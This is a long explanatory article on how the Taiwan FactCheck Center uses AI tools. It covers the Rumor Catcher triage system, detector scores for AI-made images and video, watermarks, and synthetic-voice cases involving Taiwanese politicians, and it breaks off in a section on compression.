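# How the Taiwan FactCheck Center uses AI tools in its own fact-checking

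## How the center checks a claim, and the AI system that sorts incoming rumors

The Taiwan FactCheck Center (台灣事實查核中心, or TFC) is a nonprofit that checks news stories and online rumors in Taiwan and publishes its findings. Two Taiwanese groups, the Association for Quality Journalism and the Taiwan Media Watch Foundation, announced its founding on 19 April 2018, and each gave it NT$500,000 (about US$17,000). It published its first check that July. On 1 November, according to the center's *History*, it became the first organization in East Asia to be certified by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which sets international standards for fact-checking.

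About 73 percent of fact-checking organizations have ten or fewer full-time employees, according to *【2024年事實查核形勢報告】科技公司紛畫界線 加深查核組織營運不確定性* (2025), the Taiwan FactCheck Center's article on the IFCN's annual survey. The center had seven in September 2020, it reported in the IFCN's *Taiwan FactCheck Center* (2020), and fifteen when Hung (2023) assessed it for renewal in *Taiwan FactCheck Center*. Taiwan News reported fourteen in December 2025.

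The center accepts no donations from governments, political parties or politicians, and gets most of its revenue from two American companies, Meta and Google. Meta, which owns Facebook, has paid the center since 2019 to check Chinese-language posts on Meta's platforms. The Taipei Times (2025), relaying a report in Nikkei Asia, put Meta's share of the center's revenue at nearly half and Google's at more than 30 percent. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States, and that December the center's chief executive, Chiu Chia-yi (邱家宜), warned that the center's own contract could expire within weeks. Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* reported that Meta renewed many of its contracts outside the United States to the end of 2026, often for much less money. It is unclear whether the center's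 contract is among them, but the center was still publishing in 2026.

### From a reader's report to a published check

Readers send claims to the Taiwan FactCheck Center through a chatbot or its website, and staff also find claims by monitoring the news and social platforms. The center decides which ones to check at an editorial meeting. Its published checking rules, *查核準則及說明*, list seven questions to consider: whether the claim concerns public affairs, whether it is a checkable fact rather than an opinion, how important it is to society, how much effect it could have, how widely it has spread, whether the center can check it, and whether the center has checked it before. Most of these questions call for editorial judgment, but software can help measure how widely a claim has spread and find earlier checks.

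The staff also review their statistics in weekly meetings to see that no political position gets far more checks than the others, though the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Our Fact-Checking Process* says they do not try to make the numbers equal.

A reporter then collects evidence from official documents, data and interviews with people who know the subject. In 2024 the Taiwan FactCheck Center interviewed more than 400 experts for 643 reports. Each report names the experts and lists its sources, with links or screenshots, so that readers can repeat the work. At least three staff members, including a supervisor, review the text before publication. The center rates a claim false, partly false, true or unproven (a rating added in August 2020), or in some cases gives no ruling and explains the background instead. It corrects its errors publicly.

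With a picture or recording, the reporter also has to find out where it came from. The usual tool is a reverse image search, which uses a picture or a frame of a video to find earlier copies on the web. When readers sent in a video of massed fish as the sign of a coming earthquake, the center used this method to trace the clip to an amateur fisherman, then asked a fish specialist what it showed. The method works well on cheap fakes, which are made by ordinary means such as cutting, mislabeling or retouching real material. It works less well on deepfakes, which are video, images or audio made or altered by machine learning to show something that did not happen, because wholly invented material has no earlier copy to find. It has the same limitation with synthetic voices, which are generated by AI and often imitate a particular person.

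Such fakes are made with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request (ChatGPT is an example). The center checks for them with AI detectors, software that estimates whether AI made or altered an image, video or recording. A detector returns this estimate as a percentage, called the detector score, which does not prove anything by itself.

### Rumor Catcher

The first AI system the center adopted was meant to handle the volume of incoming rumors, not to detect fakes. In 2020 the center received dozens to hundreds of rumors a day, and a single check could take more than a week, according to *台灣事實查核發展大躍進! AI不實訊息快篩平台上線* (何, 2020), a report from a workshop the center held. By December 2025 readers were sending in 200 to 300 items a day. In 2024 the center averaged fewer than two checks a day.

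Many of those items are copies of the same few rumors, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but someone has to identify the copies. Tsao Yen-heng (曹嬿恆), an analyst on the developers' side, said at a 2021 workshop that choosing topics was the fact-checkers' worst bottleneck. Reporters had to open each channel and tally the rumors by hand, according to 劉 (2021), in *【2021調查報導與事實查核工作坊】AI技術輔助事實查核 台灣展現強大科技社群力量*.

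Rumor Catcher took over the tallying. Its formal Chinese name, 不實訊息快篩平台, means roughly "quick-screening platform for misinformation". The center and the Institute for Information Industry, a Taiwanese technology research organization, began work on it in March 2020 and started a trial in mid-August, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Taiwan's fact-checkers are using AI to combat misinformation*. A team led by Chen Ping-i (陳棅易) at the institute built it after asking the center and MyGoPen, another Taiwanese fact-checking organization, how they worked. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs supported the institute's research, according to the institute's *R&D 100 Awards* (2021). The center therefore relied on government-backed software, although it turns down government donations.

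Suppose a message spreads on LINE, a messaging app popular in Taiwan, claiming that Taichung will have no tap water for five days because someone has poured pesticide into a reservoir.

Rumor Catcher first collects reports from the public. People send text, screenshots and video links to the center through its LINE chatbot, Facebook Messenger or the claims page on its website. They also report rumors to Cofacts, an independent database where the public submits rumors and volunteers answer them. *The AI filter tool helps Taiwan FactCheck Center tackle Covid-19 hoaxes* (Ho, 2021) lists these four channels as feeds into Rumor Catcher, connected one after another from the end of 2020. The early version also took in reports sent to MyGoPen. The software then compares the reports with social-media data to find more copies of each rumor.

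The system next clusters the reports, grouping different wordings of the same rumor so that staff can count them together. A search for identical wording would miss too many, since people alter a rumor as they pass it on and the same content turns up as text, picture, video or link. The Institute for Information Industry's *Cracking down Fake News from All Aspects by Technologies!* (2020) lists text mining, automatic removal of noise, and comparison across formats among the developers' methods, but gives no rule for how alike two items must be to be grouped. If the clustering works, the four reports about the reservoir end up in one group, even though the screenshot has "a week" where the text has "five days".

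The system then tracks the number of reports in each group over time. If the water rumor has six reports at ten in the morning and ninety at noon, an editor who opens the dashboard's "latest" view can see that reports of it are rising quickly, while a rumor from last week with more total reports is fading.

The last step is claim matching, in which software compares a new rumor with past fact-checks to see whether it has already been checked. Suppose there is a check from two years ago on the same story, set in Kaohsiung. Rumor Catcher groups the new reports with the old ones and links them to that check. An editor then decides what to do, and may republish the old check or turn it into an infographic. But the city is different, and a reservoir could really be polluted this time, so the editor should probably have a reporter call the water company. A match is evidence that the story is an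 old one, but neither the match nor anything else in these steps shows whether today's version is false.

### What it contributed in the 2021 outbreak

The best-documented real case comes from May 2021, when COVID-19 was spreading in Taiwan and readers were sending the center five to six times the usual number of rumors. One rumor had army chemical troops about to spray Taipei and New Taipei with a highly poisonous disinfectant. By the account in the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *資策會協助開發「謠言捕手」 加速查核團隊打擊疫情不實訊息應變力*, the first report arrived shortly before 4 p.m. on 14 May and the count shot up soon afterwards. Reporters interviewed the defense ministry, both city governments and two experts, and the center published its check after 9 p.m. (Ho's English account dates the rumor a day later. Tsao's agrees with the 14th.)

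About five hours is fast for an organization whose checks can take a week, but it is hard to say how much of that speed was due to the software. Ho mentions that several readers also telephoned the office about the rumor, so the staff had another warning, and they spent the five hours on interviews.

The system is more clearly useful for ranking rumors by how often people report them. Every Monday the center used the data to publish a list of the past week's ten most-reported rumors. Taipei raised its COVID alert to Level 3 on 15 May 2021, and the center published a top ten of COVID hoaxes the next day, according to Xie (2022). Claim matching also helped, because many rumors from 2020 came back in that wave and the center could answer them from more than 200 COVID checks it had on file. Doing this by hand, channel by channel, would have been very hard at five times the normal volume.

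The published totals deserve more caution. In June 2021 Ho credited Rumor Catcher with helping the center detect over 20,000 items since the start of the year and stop the circulation of 300 rumors. That October Summer Chen (陳慧敏), the center's editor in chief, wrote in *資策會技術協力台灣事實查核中心 榮獲兩項國際「R&D100 Awards」大獎* (陳, 2021) that 1.5 million suspicious messages had been gathered and processed during the outbreak. The larger number may include copies found on social media as well as readers' reports, but neither account explains what was counted. "Stop" is also too strong a word, since the center itself says it uses Rumor Catcher partly to watch which rumors keep spreading after a check is published.

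### The second stage: scoring a message for credibility

When the partners announced the sorting stage, they had already begun work on a second stage, in which the software was meant to help reporters judge a message by estimating how suspicious it was.

The institute proposed to do this from three kinds of evidence: a message's language, how it spread, and the account that published it. The software would calculate a risk score from language features that the developers had found to be common in false messages, such as flat assertion, emotional wording, testimony from a celebrity or an acquaintance, hypothetical scenarios, and appeals to act or to share. The reservoir message would get a higher risk score if it opened with "my cousin works at the water company" and closed with "tell everyone you love". The software would also model the relationships among the people passing a message along,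 looking for the channels that false stories tend to take, and would examine the publishing account's pictures, posts, friends list and interactions. Hsu Yu-liang (徐毓良), who presented the work for the institute, thought that accounts were relatively easy to assess and routes of spread harder.

The language part had too few examples to learn from. A classifier, software that assigns items to categories such as "rumor" and "not rumor", learns from cases that people have already labeled. Wang Chih-chien (汪志堅), a professor of information management at National Taipei University, pointed out at the 2020 workshop that American researchers could use databases of several hundred thousand false stories. Taiwan had no database close to that size. The center had published 243 checks by the end of 2019 and added 511 in 2020.

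Wang and Hsu both hoped that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, would help. Google had trained it on a huge amount of text, including Chinese, so that it could represent the meaning of words in context. Hsu gave the example of a web search for "hungry", where the useful results are restaurants rather than pages containing the word. A research team can fine-tune such a model by training it a little more on a much smaller set of labeled examples, in this case rumors. This lets the team get much more out of a few hundred or a few thousand local fact-checks. Neither man's comments make clear whether the institute's finished software ran on BERT.

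Wang and Hsu were both cautious about the technology. Wang thought that, with BERT available, the harder problem was defining what counts as suspicious. The software finds whatever grammar, routes or accounts its makers have decided are suspicious, and researchers disagreed about all three. He saw politicians' statements as especially difficult unless they contained a checkable figure such as GDP or the unemployment rate, because so many disputes are about quotes taken out of context. Hsu guessed that machines might begin to judge misinformation in three to five years, but that they might never be able to do the part of the work that involves asking experts, 何 reported.

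Ku Lun-wei (古倫維), a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, later made a more basic objection on the center's podcast. *生成式AI助攻真新聞,但仍需「真人掛保證」* (張) summarizes the interview. Ku said early research on fake news relied mostly on models that sort stories into true and false, but that judgment depends on subtle cultural and local differences. Models from abroad make mistakes in Taiwan, and some cannot recognize humor or veiled wording in Taiwanese news. Skewed training data causes further errors. She said it is a problem if no real person vouches for the result. Her team had turned to helping accurate news reach more readers.

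Ku was talking about classifiers in general, not Rumor Catcher specifically. The institute partly addressed her point by building its list of language features from Taiwanese rumors and with Taiwanese fact-checkers. But a parody of an alarmist family-group message has the same features as the real thing, and so does a sincere, accurate warning from a worried aunt, so a score based on style will tend to flag all three. Clustering and claim matching mostly avoid this problem because they only check whether two messages tell the same story. A mistake there might waste a minute of an editor's time or cause a trend to be missed, but it wouldn't produce a wrong verdict.

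Some of the second stage did reach users. Xie described AI that flagged the typical hooks of misinformation for the center's staff in 2022. Xie also described Check it Out, a simplified public version from the institute that gave a risk rating to any text a user pasted in. A security team at the institute analyzed routes and accounts and passed its findings to other organizations to act on.

### Whether the center still uses it

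There are fewer accounts of Rumor Catcher in use after 2022. Summer Chen spoke of it in the present tense in an undated interview, apparently from 2022, with Meedan, a nonprofit that makes tools for fact-checkers. In its 2023 application to the IFCN, the center described its way of ranking claims differently. It said it collected claims with a chatbot and tracked their reach with "various social research tools", including Meta's CrowdTangle, a service for tracking posts. The center's current English description still mentions the chatbot and research tools but doesn't name any product. Its AI policy lists current uses, from topic research and transcripts to detecting AI-made images and voices, but doesn't include sorting rumors.

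That would fit either a system the center has dropped or one so routine that nobody there thinks of it as AI any more. No public account settles whether Rumor Catcher is still running or what replaced it, and neither the center nor the institute appears to have published an accuracy rate or a measurement of the time saved.

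## AI detectors in checks of images and video

The center has used detectors made by outside companies to check whether videos were filmed or generated by AI. Rumor Catcher could show editors which videos were spreading, but it couldn't make this check. The center's staff also teach people to use detectors. At a July 2024 camp for high-school students, one of its reporters introduced detection websites along with reverse image search and Google Street View.

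### What a detector does

A typical image detector analyzes only the picture, without information about who posted it, what the caption claims or whether an animal it shows exists. To check a video, a fact-checker can upload single frames, or the software can take them from the clip. Some detectors also analyze how the picture changes between frames.

A detector is a classifier, like the software for scoring rumors. Developers train it on labeled pictures, some from cameras and some from image generators. It can learn very fine differences, such as noise unlike a camera sensor's, or faint repeating patterns from the way a generator builds an image. The developers don't write these differences down as rules, and they often can't list the ones that the finished software relies on.

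The software combines any traces it finds in a new picture into the detector score. A score near 100 means that the picture strongly resembles the AI-made pictures in the training collection, not that AI made 100 percent of it. A picture from a new generator may score low because the collection had nothing like it, and a heavily filtered photograph may score high.

Detectors also did better on photos than on video in a 2025 comparison, according to its abstract, as quoted on the blog ahmettulga (2026). Several photo detectors got weighted scores above 80 percent, while video detectors were only moderately effective. The most versatile product was Hive Moderation, one of the two detectors that the center used on a video of a bird in a hat.

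### The bird in the hat

In November 2024, a video of a bird that seemed to be wearing a conical bamboo hat spread in Taiwan with a caption about the wonders of the world. In a report dated 27 November, the Taiwan FactCheck Center rated the claim false because AI had generated the bird.

The reporter first examined the video by eye. The hat and tail ornaments looked man-made, and the picture blurred briefly and unnaturally when the bird turned its head. From this, the center concluded only that it could not rule out AI. The reporter then ran frames from the video through two detectors. Hive Moderation returned scores of 98.4 and 99.1 percent, and Sightengine returned 99 percent. Two foreign fact-checking organizations, Teyit in Turkey and Vishvas News in India, had also concluded that the bird was AI-made. A reverse image search turned up many similar videos on Facebook, YouTube and Pinterest,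 all showing two birds on a branch wearing hats, jewels and flowers. The center thought that similar AI models had probably produced them.

Without the scores, the verdict would rest on the blur, the foreign checks and the similar videos. The blur is weak evidence, since ordinary video compression can also smear a fast movement. The foreign checks depend on their own evidence, and if Teyit and Vishvas News ran the same detectors, their agreement adds little. The similar videos are the strongest evidence of the three. Dozens of matching pairs, all posed the same way, look AI-generated, whereas a single odd bird could be somebody's pet in a costume.

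That evidence is probably enough to reject the claim that the bird is a natural wonder. It is weaker proof that AI made this particular clip, because the center did not find its creator. That conclusion depends heavily on the detectors' scores. An ornithologist could have helped determine whether such a species exists, as the fish specialist helped with the earthquake rumor, but the report doesn't cite one.

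Finding the creator can make a score almost unnecessary. 張 (2026), in *當Sora遇見幽浮*, described a clip of a supposed flying saucer in Arizona that fact-checkers traced to an Instagram account. The account's owner claimed to be a visual-effects artist who used AI tools, and had tagged the clip as AI-generated. (張 doesn't name the fact-checkers, so the work may not be the center's.)

### Why a score of 99 percent is not a 99 percent chance

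The center's report on the bird presents the detector scores as the probability that AI made the pictures. This reading is wrong unless the detector's maker has checked the scores against a mix of real and fake material like the one the fact-checker faces, though detector websites encourage it.

The mix of real and fake clips affects how many flagged clips are actually fake, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose readers send in 200 fake clips and 800 real ones. A detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real clips would flag 180 fakes and 40 real clips. Nearly one in five of the 220 flagged clips would be real, even though the detector wrongly flags only one real clip in twenty.

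The table repeats the calculation for a detector that catches half the fakes, and then for the better detector in a stream of clips where fakes are rare. All the figures are invented. In every row, the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of real clips.

| Per 1,000 clips | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Flagged clips that are fake | Unflagged clips that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% fake, detector catches 90% | 180 | 40 | 82% | 3% |
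| 20% fake, detector catches 50% | 100 | 40 | 71% | 12% |
| 2% fake, detector catches 90% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 0.2% |

The weaker detector's flags still have some value, but its bigger problem is that it misses fakes. Of the 860 clips it doesn't flag, 100 are fake, so a clean result is little reassurance that a clip is real. In the last row, most of the flagged clips are real, even though the detector is exactly as good as in the first row.

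The meaning of a single score also depends on how many of the pictures being checked are fake. Suppose a company tests its detector on equal numbers of real and fake pictures, and exactly 98.4 percent of the pictures that score 98.4 are fake. If only 20 percent of the pictures a fact-checker receives are fake, a picture with that score has about a 94 percent chance of being fake. If 2 percent are fake, the chance is about 56 percent. Nobody has published the share of fakes among the pictures people send to the center. It is presumably higher than on social media as a whole, because people send in what they already suspect. The picture of a bird in a jeweled hat, for example, was highly suspect before anyone ran a detector.

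A second detector can help a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two detectors are each as good as the one in the table's first row and their errors are unrelated, both will flag 162 of the 200 fakes and only 2 of the 800 real clips. Nearly 99 percent of the clips that both flag are then fake. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 82 percent. Hive Moderation and Sightengine fall somewhere between these extremes, but it is hard to say where. Hive Moderation's two scores for the bird are even less independent, since they come from one detector and one video.

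張 wrote that detectors also often disagree, and that fact-checkers trace the source with a reverse image search and compare several detectors, then examine the picture closely and consult experts. 張 also reported a detector score of 91.5 percent for AI-made videos of the US military finding a giant UFO, which spread after the Pentagon released files in May 2026. 張 did not name the detector or who ran it, so readers can do very little with the score.

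### Checks that rest on an original

The center had much better evidence against a fake video of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, which circulated on TikTok from December 2023, shortly before Taiwan's presidential election. In it, Xi appeared to tell the Taiwanese to cherish their right to vote and not mess it up. An account that regularly mocked Xi was among the first to post it, seemingly as a joke. Other users added text to make Xi appear to support candidates from Taiwan's two main opposition parties.

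The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing*, an analysis by its research fellow Wei-Ping Li, describes how the center traced the TikTok video to its source, 2018 news footage of Xi at a meeting. In the original, Xi talked mainly about talent and innovation in China and did not mention Taiwan. Compared with the original, the TikTok version had a thin line across the forehead and signs of alteration around the edge of the face. The center concluded that somebody had most likely used deepfake technology to change Xi's expression and lips. The analysis cites no detector score for the video. A score was hardly needed, because anyone who plays the two clips can see that the words in the fake don't fit the meeting.

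Nobody could do the same for the bird, which has no original.

A case from 2026 shows how much more an original can reveal than a score. On 28 April a student on a scooter hit a police officer in Tainan from behind, and a tour bus then ran the officer over. A clip that looked like surveillance footage showed the student checking the scooter for damage again and again while ignoring the victim, and many people attacked her online. The center compared the clip with the real surveillance footage, according to Newtalk's *台南警車禍畫面遭AI變造* (2026). In the real footage only the student and a man in a dark jacket were there, and they looked at the damage once. The altered version repeated the action and added a person in white. Newtalk's account mentions no detector. A high score would have suggested that AI had been at work somewhere in the clip, but not that the detail people were angry about was the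 false part. (Doublethink Lab, a separate Taiwanese research group, traced the clip's spread to a suspected Chinese content farm.)

The Taiwan FactCheck Center's short summaries of its checks from early 2025 don't name detectors either, though the reporters may have used them. Some of the summaries give other evidence. For a video in which Elon Musk seemed to discuss why many countries dislike China, the center found the original interview, which was about artificial intelligence. Another video, about Taiwan joining the UN Security Council, showed a supposed senior EU adviser, but the center found that the EU's official bodies employed no such person. The center also checked a picture of a "skeleton flower" whose petals turn transparent in water. A flower like that does grow in Japan, but the center found that the real plant has different petals, stamens and leaves.

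The Taiwan FactCheck Center cited StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organization, in its check of an image of four Ukrainian sisters who had supposedly lost limbs in the war. Some Taiwanese media used a picture of a Delta Air Lines crash in Toronto, and the center's summary of that check gives only the finding that AI had made the picture.

Repetition is sometimes the best clue when checking a video. StopFake published an account of the center's work on AI-made videos in which foreigners praise Taiwan. The center searched for the phrase "royal family coming to Taiwan for treatment" and found more than ten near-identical stories, which is good evidence of a template regardless of a detector's result for the images.

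FactLink, another Taiwanese fact-checking group, also settled the best-known Taiwanese case of late 2026 by finding the original video. Before the local elections of 28 November, a 23-second video appeared to show Puma Shen (沈伯洋), a candidate for mayor of Taipei, breathing out smoke in a drugged daze. Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战* (2026) reported that FactLink found the Chinese internet user's video from which the forger had taken the scene before swapping the face. The Taiwan FactCheck Center does not appear to have published a check of the fake. In a late 2024 report, the center had named Shen among the politicians whose faces Chinese social-media accounts were using in deepfakes. The clips in that report mostly put false speech over real footage.

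### Scores without reasons

FactLink asked Hsu Chih-Chung (許志仲), a Taiwanese researcher who works on detecting AI-made images, to examine its video, and he confirmed that AI had generated part of it. The center also consults Hsu, and had him use his own detector to examine a doctored video of Lai Ching-te, now Taiwan's president.

At the center's July 2024 workshop, Hsu complained that none of the free detectors gave a detailed report of its analysis, which leaves "AI judging AI" a black box to the public. He said an explanation would save fact-checkers a lot of searching. If the software marked the bird's neck, for instance, a reporter could look at that spot frame by frame and decide whether the flaw was real.

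This is especially awkward for the center because its fact-checking rules promise evidence that readers can recheck themselves. A reader can upload the bird to Hive Moderation and perhaps get a similar number, but won't learn how the software produced it. If the company has updated the software since 2024, the reader may get a different number and have no way to tell which is better.

Hsu said on the center's podcast that generators were improving faster than detectors and that detection would only get harder. A face swap leaves clues where the false part meets the real one, but a wholly generated picture has no such join. If the person shown is famous, a fact-checker can give face-recognition software genuine pictures for comparison, but Hsu thought the software had probably reached its limit when nobody knows the person. He therefore wanted the makers of AI tools to mark their output from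 the start, and governments and industry to hold to that rule.

### Watermarks

Detectors such as Hive Moderation infer an image's origin from traces that the generator left by accident. A watermark is a pattern, too faint to see, that the generator is designed to add as it makes an image. A matching program later searches for that pattern. Because the developers choose the pattern, they can make it very unlikely that an ordinary photograph contains it by chance. The method works only if the company behind the generator takes part.

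The most widely used system is Google's SynthID. Google opened its checking website to everyone on 7 October 2026, after a trial with journalists and researchers. The site checks images, video and audio from Google and its partners OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026). Google has put its SynthID watermark on more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, according to 中央社's *Google開放AI浮水印偵測 查不到就是真照片？* (2026), a company-written item carried by Taiwan's Central News Agency.

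When the watermark is present, it can quickly settle where an image came from. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes how the watermark exposed a hoax picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell, even after people had screenshotted it and shared it on several platforms. But some editing can still damage the watermark, and many open-source generators never add one, so its absence is weak evidence that a picture is real. A picture with the watermark may also be a real photograph that somebody only retouched with AI.

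The checking software can also be wrong. In October 2026 Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, found that Google's site had labeled five apparently real images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. Google then updated the site. Google's chatbot Gemini can also check for the mark. Lead Stories' *google gemini synthid detector confuses results within same chat* (2026) reported that earlier that year, when a user uploaded another file in the same conversation, Gemini seemed to repeat the result for the first. Google said in July that it had fixed this.

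The center has publicized Hsu's argument for watermarks, but it does not appear to have published a check that relies on SynthID. Its staff deal more often with visible watermarks, the logos that apps such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu stamp on videos. Chen Po-hua (陳柏樺), the center's education director, said in the interview with Hsu that these logos often mislead fact-checkers because they may come from someone who reposted the clip rather than its creator.

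Taiwan's government has since moved some way toward what Hsu wanted. On 25 October 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs proposed that creators label their AI-made images and videos, that platforms detect and label any that creators don't, and that users be able to report the rest. 中央社 reported the next day that the ministry was still negotiating with the platforms. LINE would at first label only advertisements and other public content, because private messages raise privacy concerns, so fakes shared in family chat groups would still be unlabeled.

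## Synthetic voices and the limits of detectors on Mandarin recordings

In November 2023 Taiwan's two main opposition parties, the Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party, agreed to cooperate in the presidential election and then fell out over how to interpret the polls. Around that time a 27-second YouTube video appeared to show Lai Ching-te, the ruling party's candidate, praising the alliance. He seemed to say that both parties represented mainstream opinion and would make the right team whichever of their candidates ran for president.

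An AI tool could not determine whether the video of Lai was real. Chen Pei-huang (陳培煌), deputy editor of the Taiwan FactCheck Center, described the case at the center's July 2024 workshop but did not name the tool. A reverse image search on a screenshot led to the original interview, which several television channels had streamed live on 16 November. In it Lai said the two parties did *not* represent mainstream opinion and would *not* make a good team. The fake left out the "not", which is a single syllable in Mandarin (不, *bu*).

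The forger probably did more than cut that syllable from the soundtrack. The Taiwan FactCheck Center noted in its report on the video that the fake sometimes replaces Lai's words with synonyms. Wang Hsin-min (王新民), a speech researcher at Academia Sinica, found that the voice didn't fit the lips even where the words were the same as in the original. It looks as though somebody used an imitation of Lai's voice to read a changed script, then cut the picture to match. The center found visible jumps at 11, 17 and 22 seconds, and six places where lips and speech didn't match.

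Wang thought the voice was AI-made because it was slower and duller than the real one. Liao Yuan-fu (廖元甫), a professor at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, agreed, but said that complete certainty would require a spectral analysis, which examines how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies. Hsu Chih-Chung used his own detector and concluded that the picture was probably a cheap fake rather than a face swap, and that the sound might have been altered. He also noticed that the picture was poor but the sound was clean, with a regular knocking instead of the background noise of an outdoor interview.

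The original interview is enough to show that the video is false. The finding that AI made the voice rests mostly on the judgment of two specialists who listened to it, and the center acknowledged at the time that someone might have dubbed it another way. By July 2024, Chen Pei-huang was calling the voice AI-made without that caveat.

### Real pictures with a false soundtrack

A detector that samples frames from this video gets real pictures of Lai, with no face-swap seam to find. A low score would be correct but useless, because the deception is in the audio. The cuts in the video prove little, since news programs routinely cut interviews.

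Wang said this kind of small change takes less skill than inventing a whole speech and is harder for viewers to spot. A forger who generates everything also has to generate convincing mouth movements or blur the mouth, but most of the mouth movements in this video were Lai's own.

Software can check whether a speaker's lips match the sound, but legitimate dubbing also produces a mismatch. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test from suspect media that people had flagged in 2024, and trained staff labelled each item as real or fake. One of the staff's common mistakes was confusing dubbed footage with footage in which AI had changed the lips.

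The remaining option is to test the soundtrack separately. An audio detector works much like an image detector, but looks for patterns in the sound wave or its frequencies. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* reports that one open-source audio detector did slightly worse than chance on the 2024 recordings, although it had separated real from fake almost perfectly on the older test in its original publication.

*MADBench* (2026) tested a case closer to the Lai video. It kept the video authentic and altered the speech and the background sound independently. Existing detectors failed on both alterations, and false background sound also made false speech harder to detect. The Lai video combined the two problems because it had a new voice and had lost its outdoor background sound.

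It is unclear what the center's tool returned. Chen Pei-huang said that it could not identify the video, and complained that such tools sometimes give ambiguous answers. An ambiguous answer might be a score near 50 percent. But some detectors return no result for a file, for example because it is too long or shows a face in too few frames. Chandra and colleagues excluded these cases when they calculated each detector's accuracy. That is reasonable for comparing software, but it means a fact-checker may get no usable answer more often than the published accuracy suggests.

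The same trick appeared in English that winter. A 20-second video showed Rob Wittman, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, apparently endorsing Lai. The center searched YouTube for his name and found an interview he had given to WUSA9, a Washington television station, on 2 March 2022. His tie, his lapel pins and a man in gray behind him all matched the video. The reporter used the passers-by to trace the footage to two parts of the interview, 1:47 to 1:53 and 1:59 to 2:12. In the interview, Wittman talked about the US economy, COVID and sanctions on Russia. The voice in the fake was completely different and didn't match his lip movements, but the fact-check doesn't mention a detector.

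The center's accounts differ on when this video appeared. The workshop report puts it on polling day, 13 January 2024, while Li (2024), in *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, puts it in late December. Late December must be right, because the Taiwan FactCheck Center's check, *【影音變造】網傳影片「美國聯邦眾議員軍事委員會副主席魏特曼12月29日受訪公開為台灣某黨總統候選人拉票」?* (2023), is dated 30 December and reports that the video had been spreading on Facebook since the 29th.

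Li adds that Taiwanese viewers know how Lai talks and what he would never say, but few of them know the voice or opinions of Wittman, an American congressman. They were therefore much less likely to notice that anything was wrong in his case.

Forgers have since become better at faking lip movements. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center, the deepfakes of Taiwanese politicians that Chinese accounts have produced since October 2024 usually alter the mouth in real footage as well as imitating the voice. In one, Yu Shyi-kun (游錫堃), a former speaker of the legislature, seemed to berate the legislator Wang Yi-chuan (王義川). An analysis platform rated the video as very probably a deepfake. The center also had better evidence from the date of the footage, which came from an interview in May 2023, before Wang became a legislator in December 2024.

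### Recordings without an original

A voice on its own is harder to check, because there may be no footage to trace. In the recording that the center's English articles call "immoral Lai", a voice like Lai's complained about scandals in his own party and shortages of masks and COVID tests. The speaker called himself *Lai Quede*, a pun on Lai's name that means roughly "Lai the immoral". The voice ran for 52 seconds over edited news clips.

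The Taiwan FactCheck Center traced the recording to a YouTube account with 25 subscribers, which had posted it on 18 December 2023. Nothing like it appeared in the press or in Lai's recent public remarks. The reporter thought it sounded mechanical and flat. A multimedia forensics platform labelled it a "tampered file", and after his own tests and comparisons, Hsu said the voice was synthetic.

Software flagged a fake of Lai speaking Mandarin only weeks after a tool had failed on another. The center doesn't say whether it used the same tool both times, but language alone probably doesn't explain the earlier failure. A result of "tampered" could mean either a cut in a real recording or an invented voice, so the more specific finding depends on Hsu.

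The center played a smaller part in the case of a recording said to be of Ko Wen-je, the Taiwan People's Party candidate. In August 2023, several news outlets received an email with a 58-second audio file, supposedly from an internal party meeting. In broken, illogical sentences, a voice like Ko's said that people were being paid to turn out for Lai on his visit to the United States. The party denied that the voice was Ko's and went to the authorities. The center reported that the Investigation Bureau, part of Taiwan's justice ministry, announced on 25 August that detection software had found a very high probability of a deepfake.

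The software came from the American company Reality Defender, according to a Central News Agency report cited in 404 Media's *Taiwan Claims Deepfake Audio Is Defaming a Presidential Candidate*, but the company would not confirm this. Chandra and colleagues tested detectors from seven suppliers, including Reality Defender and Hive, but their contracts required anonymous results, so readers cannot tell how either company's detector performed. Without an original or a published analysis, the public case against the Ko recording is weaker than the case against the Lai video. A party's denial is some evidence that a recording is fake, but a politician would also have strong reason to deny a genuine leak.

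Another fake shows that a tool's findings can be misleading. After Lai took office on 20 May 2024, a "leaked" recording seemed to capture him complaining about his predecessor, Tsai Ing-wen. Asia Fact Check Lab, a separate group at Radio Free Asia, ran it through a detection platform. The lab's director, Lee Chih-te (李志德), said at the center's 2024 workshop that the platform found no clear signs of editing and that its voice comparison showed a close match with Lai.

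Neither result is good evidence that the recording is real. A synthetic voice generated in one piece has no cuts to find. A voice comparison measures how much a recording sounds like a particular person, and voice-cloning programs are designed to produce that likeness. Lee's team instead traced the file to a Chinese platform, where the account that posted it had posted falsehoods before. They also noticed popping sounds from a voice close to the microphone, which is odd in a secret recording, and that the speaker never seemed to pause or breathe. Radio Free Asia's *Top 5 debunks of 2024* (2024) called the recording the lab's first case that probably involved an AI voice.

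The Taiwan FactCheck Center tested what may be the same recording, and a platform rated it as very probably tampered with. It also found that several YouTube accounts had posted the clip on inauguration day. The accounts were all a few days old and had no other videos.

A poor voice match is more informative than a good one. The Taiwan FactCheck Center later checked a video that supposedly showed Lai giving a speech 20 years ago. Hsu's voice-recognition system gave the voice a similarity score of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, while genuine recordings usually score above 0.75. Hsu said noise or synthesis could explain the gap, the center reported. Hive Moderation found a high probability that part of the audio was AI-made or deepfake content. The center then found the original footage, from October 2023, in which Lai does not make the remarks heard in the video.

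### Compression, poor quality and short clips

When people upload or forward a recording, the app usually compresses it, discarding detail that listeners and viewers are unlikely to miss. That detail often contains the traces a detector needs. The next platform may compress the file again.

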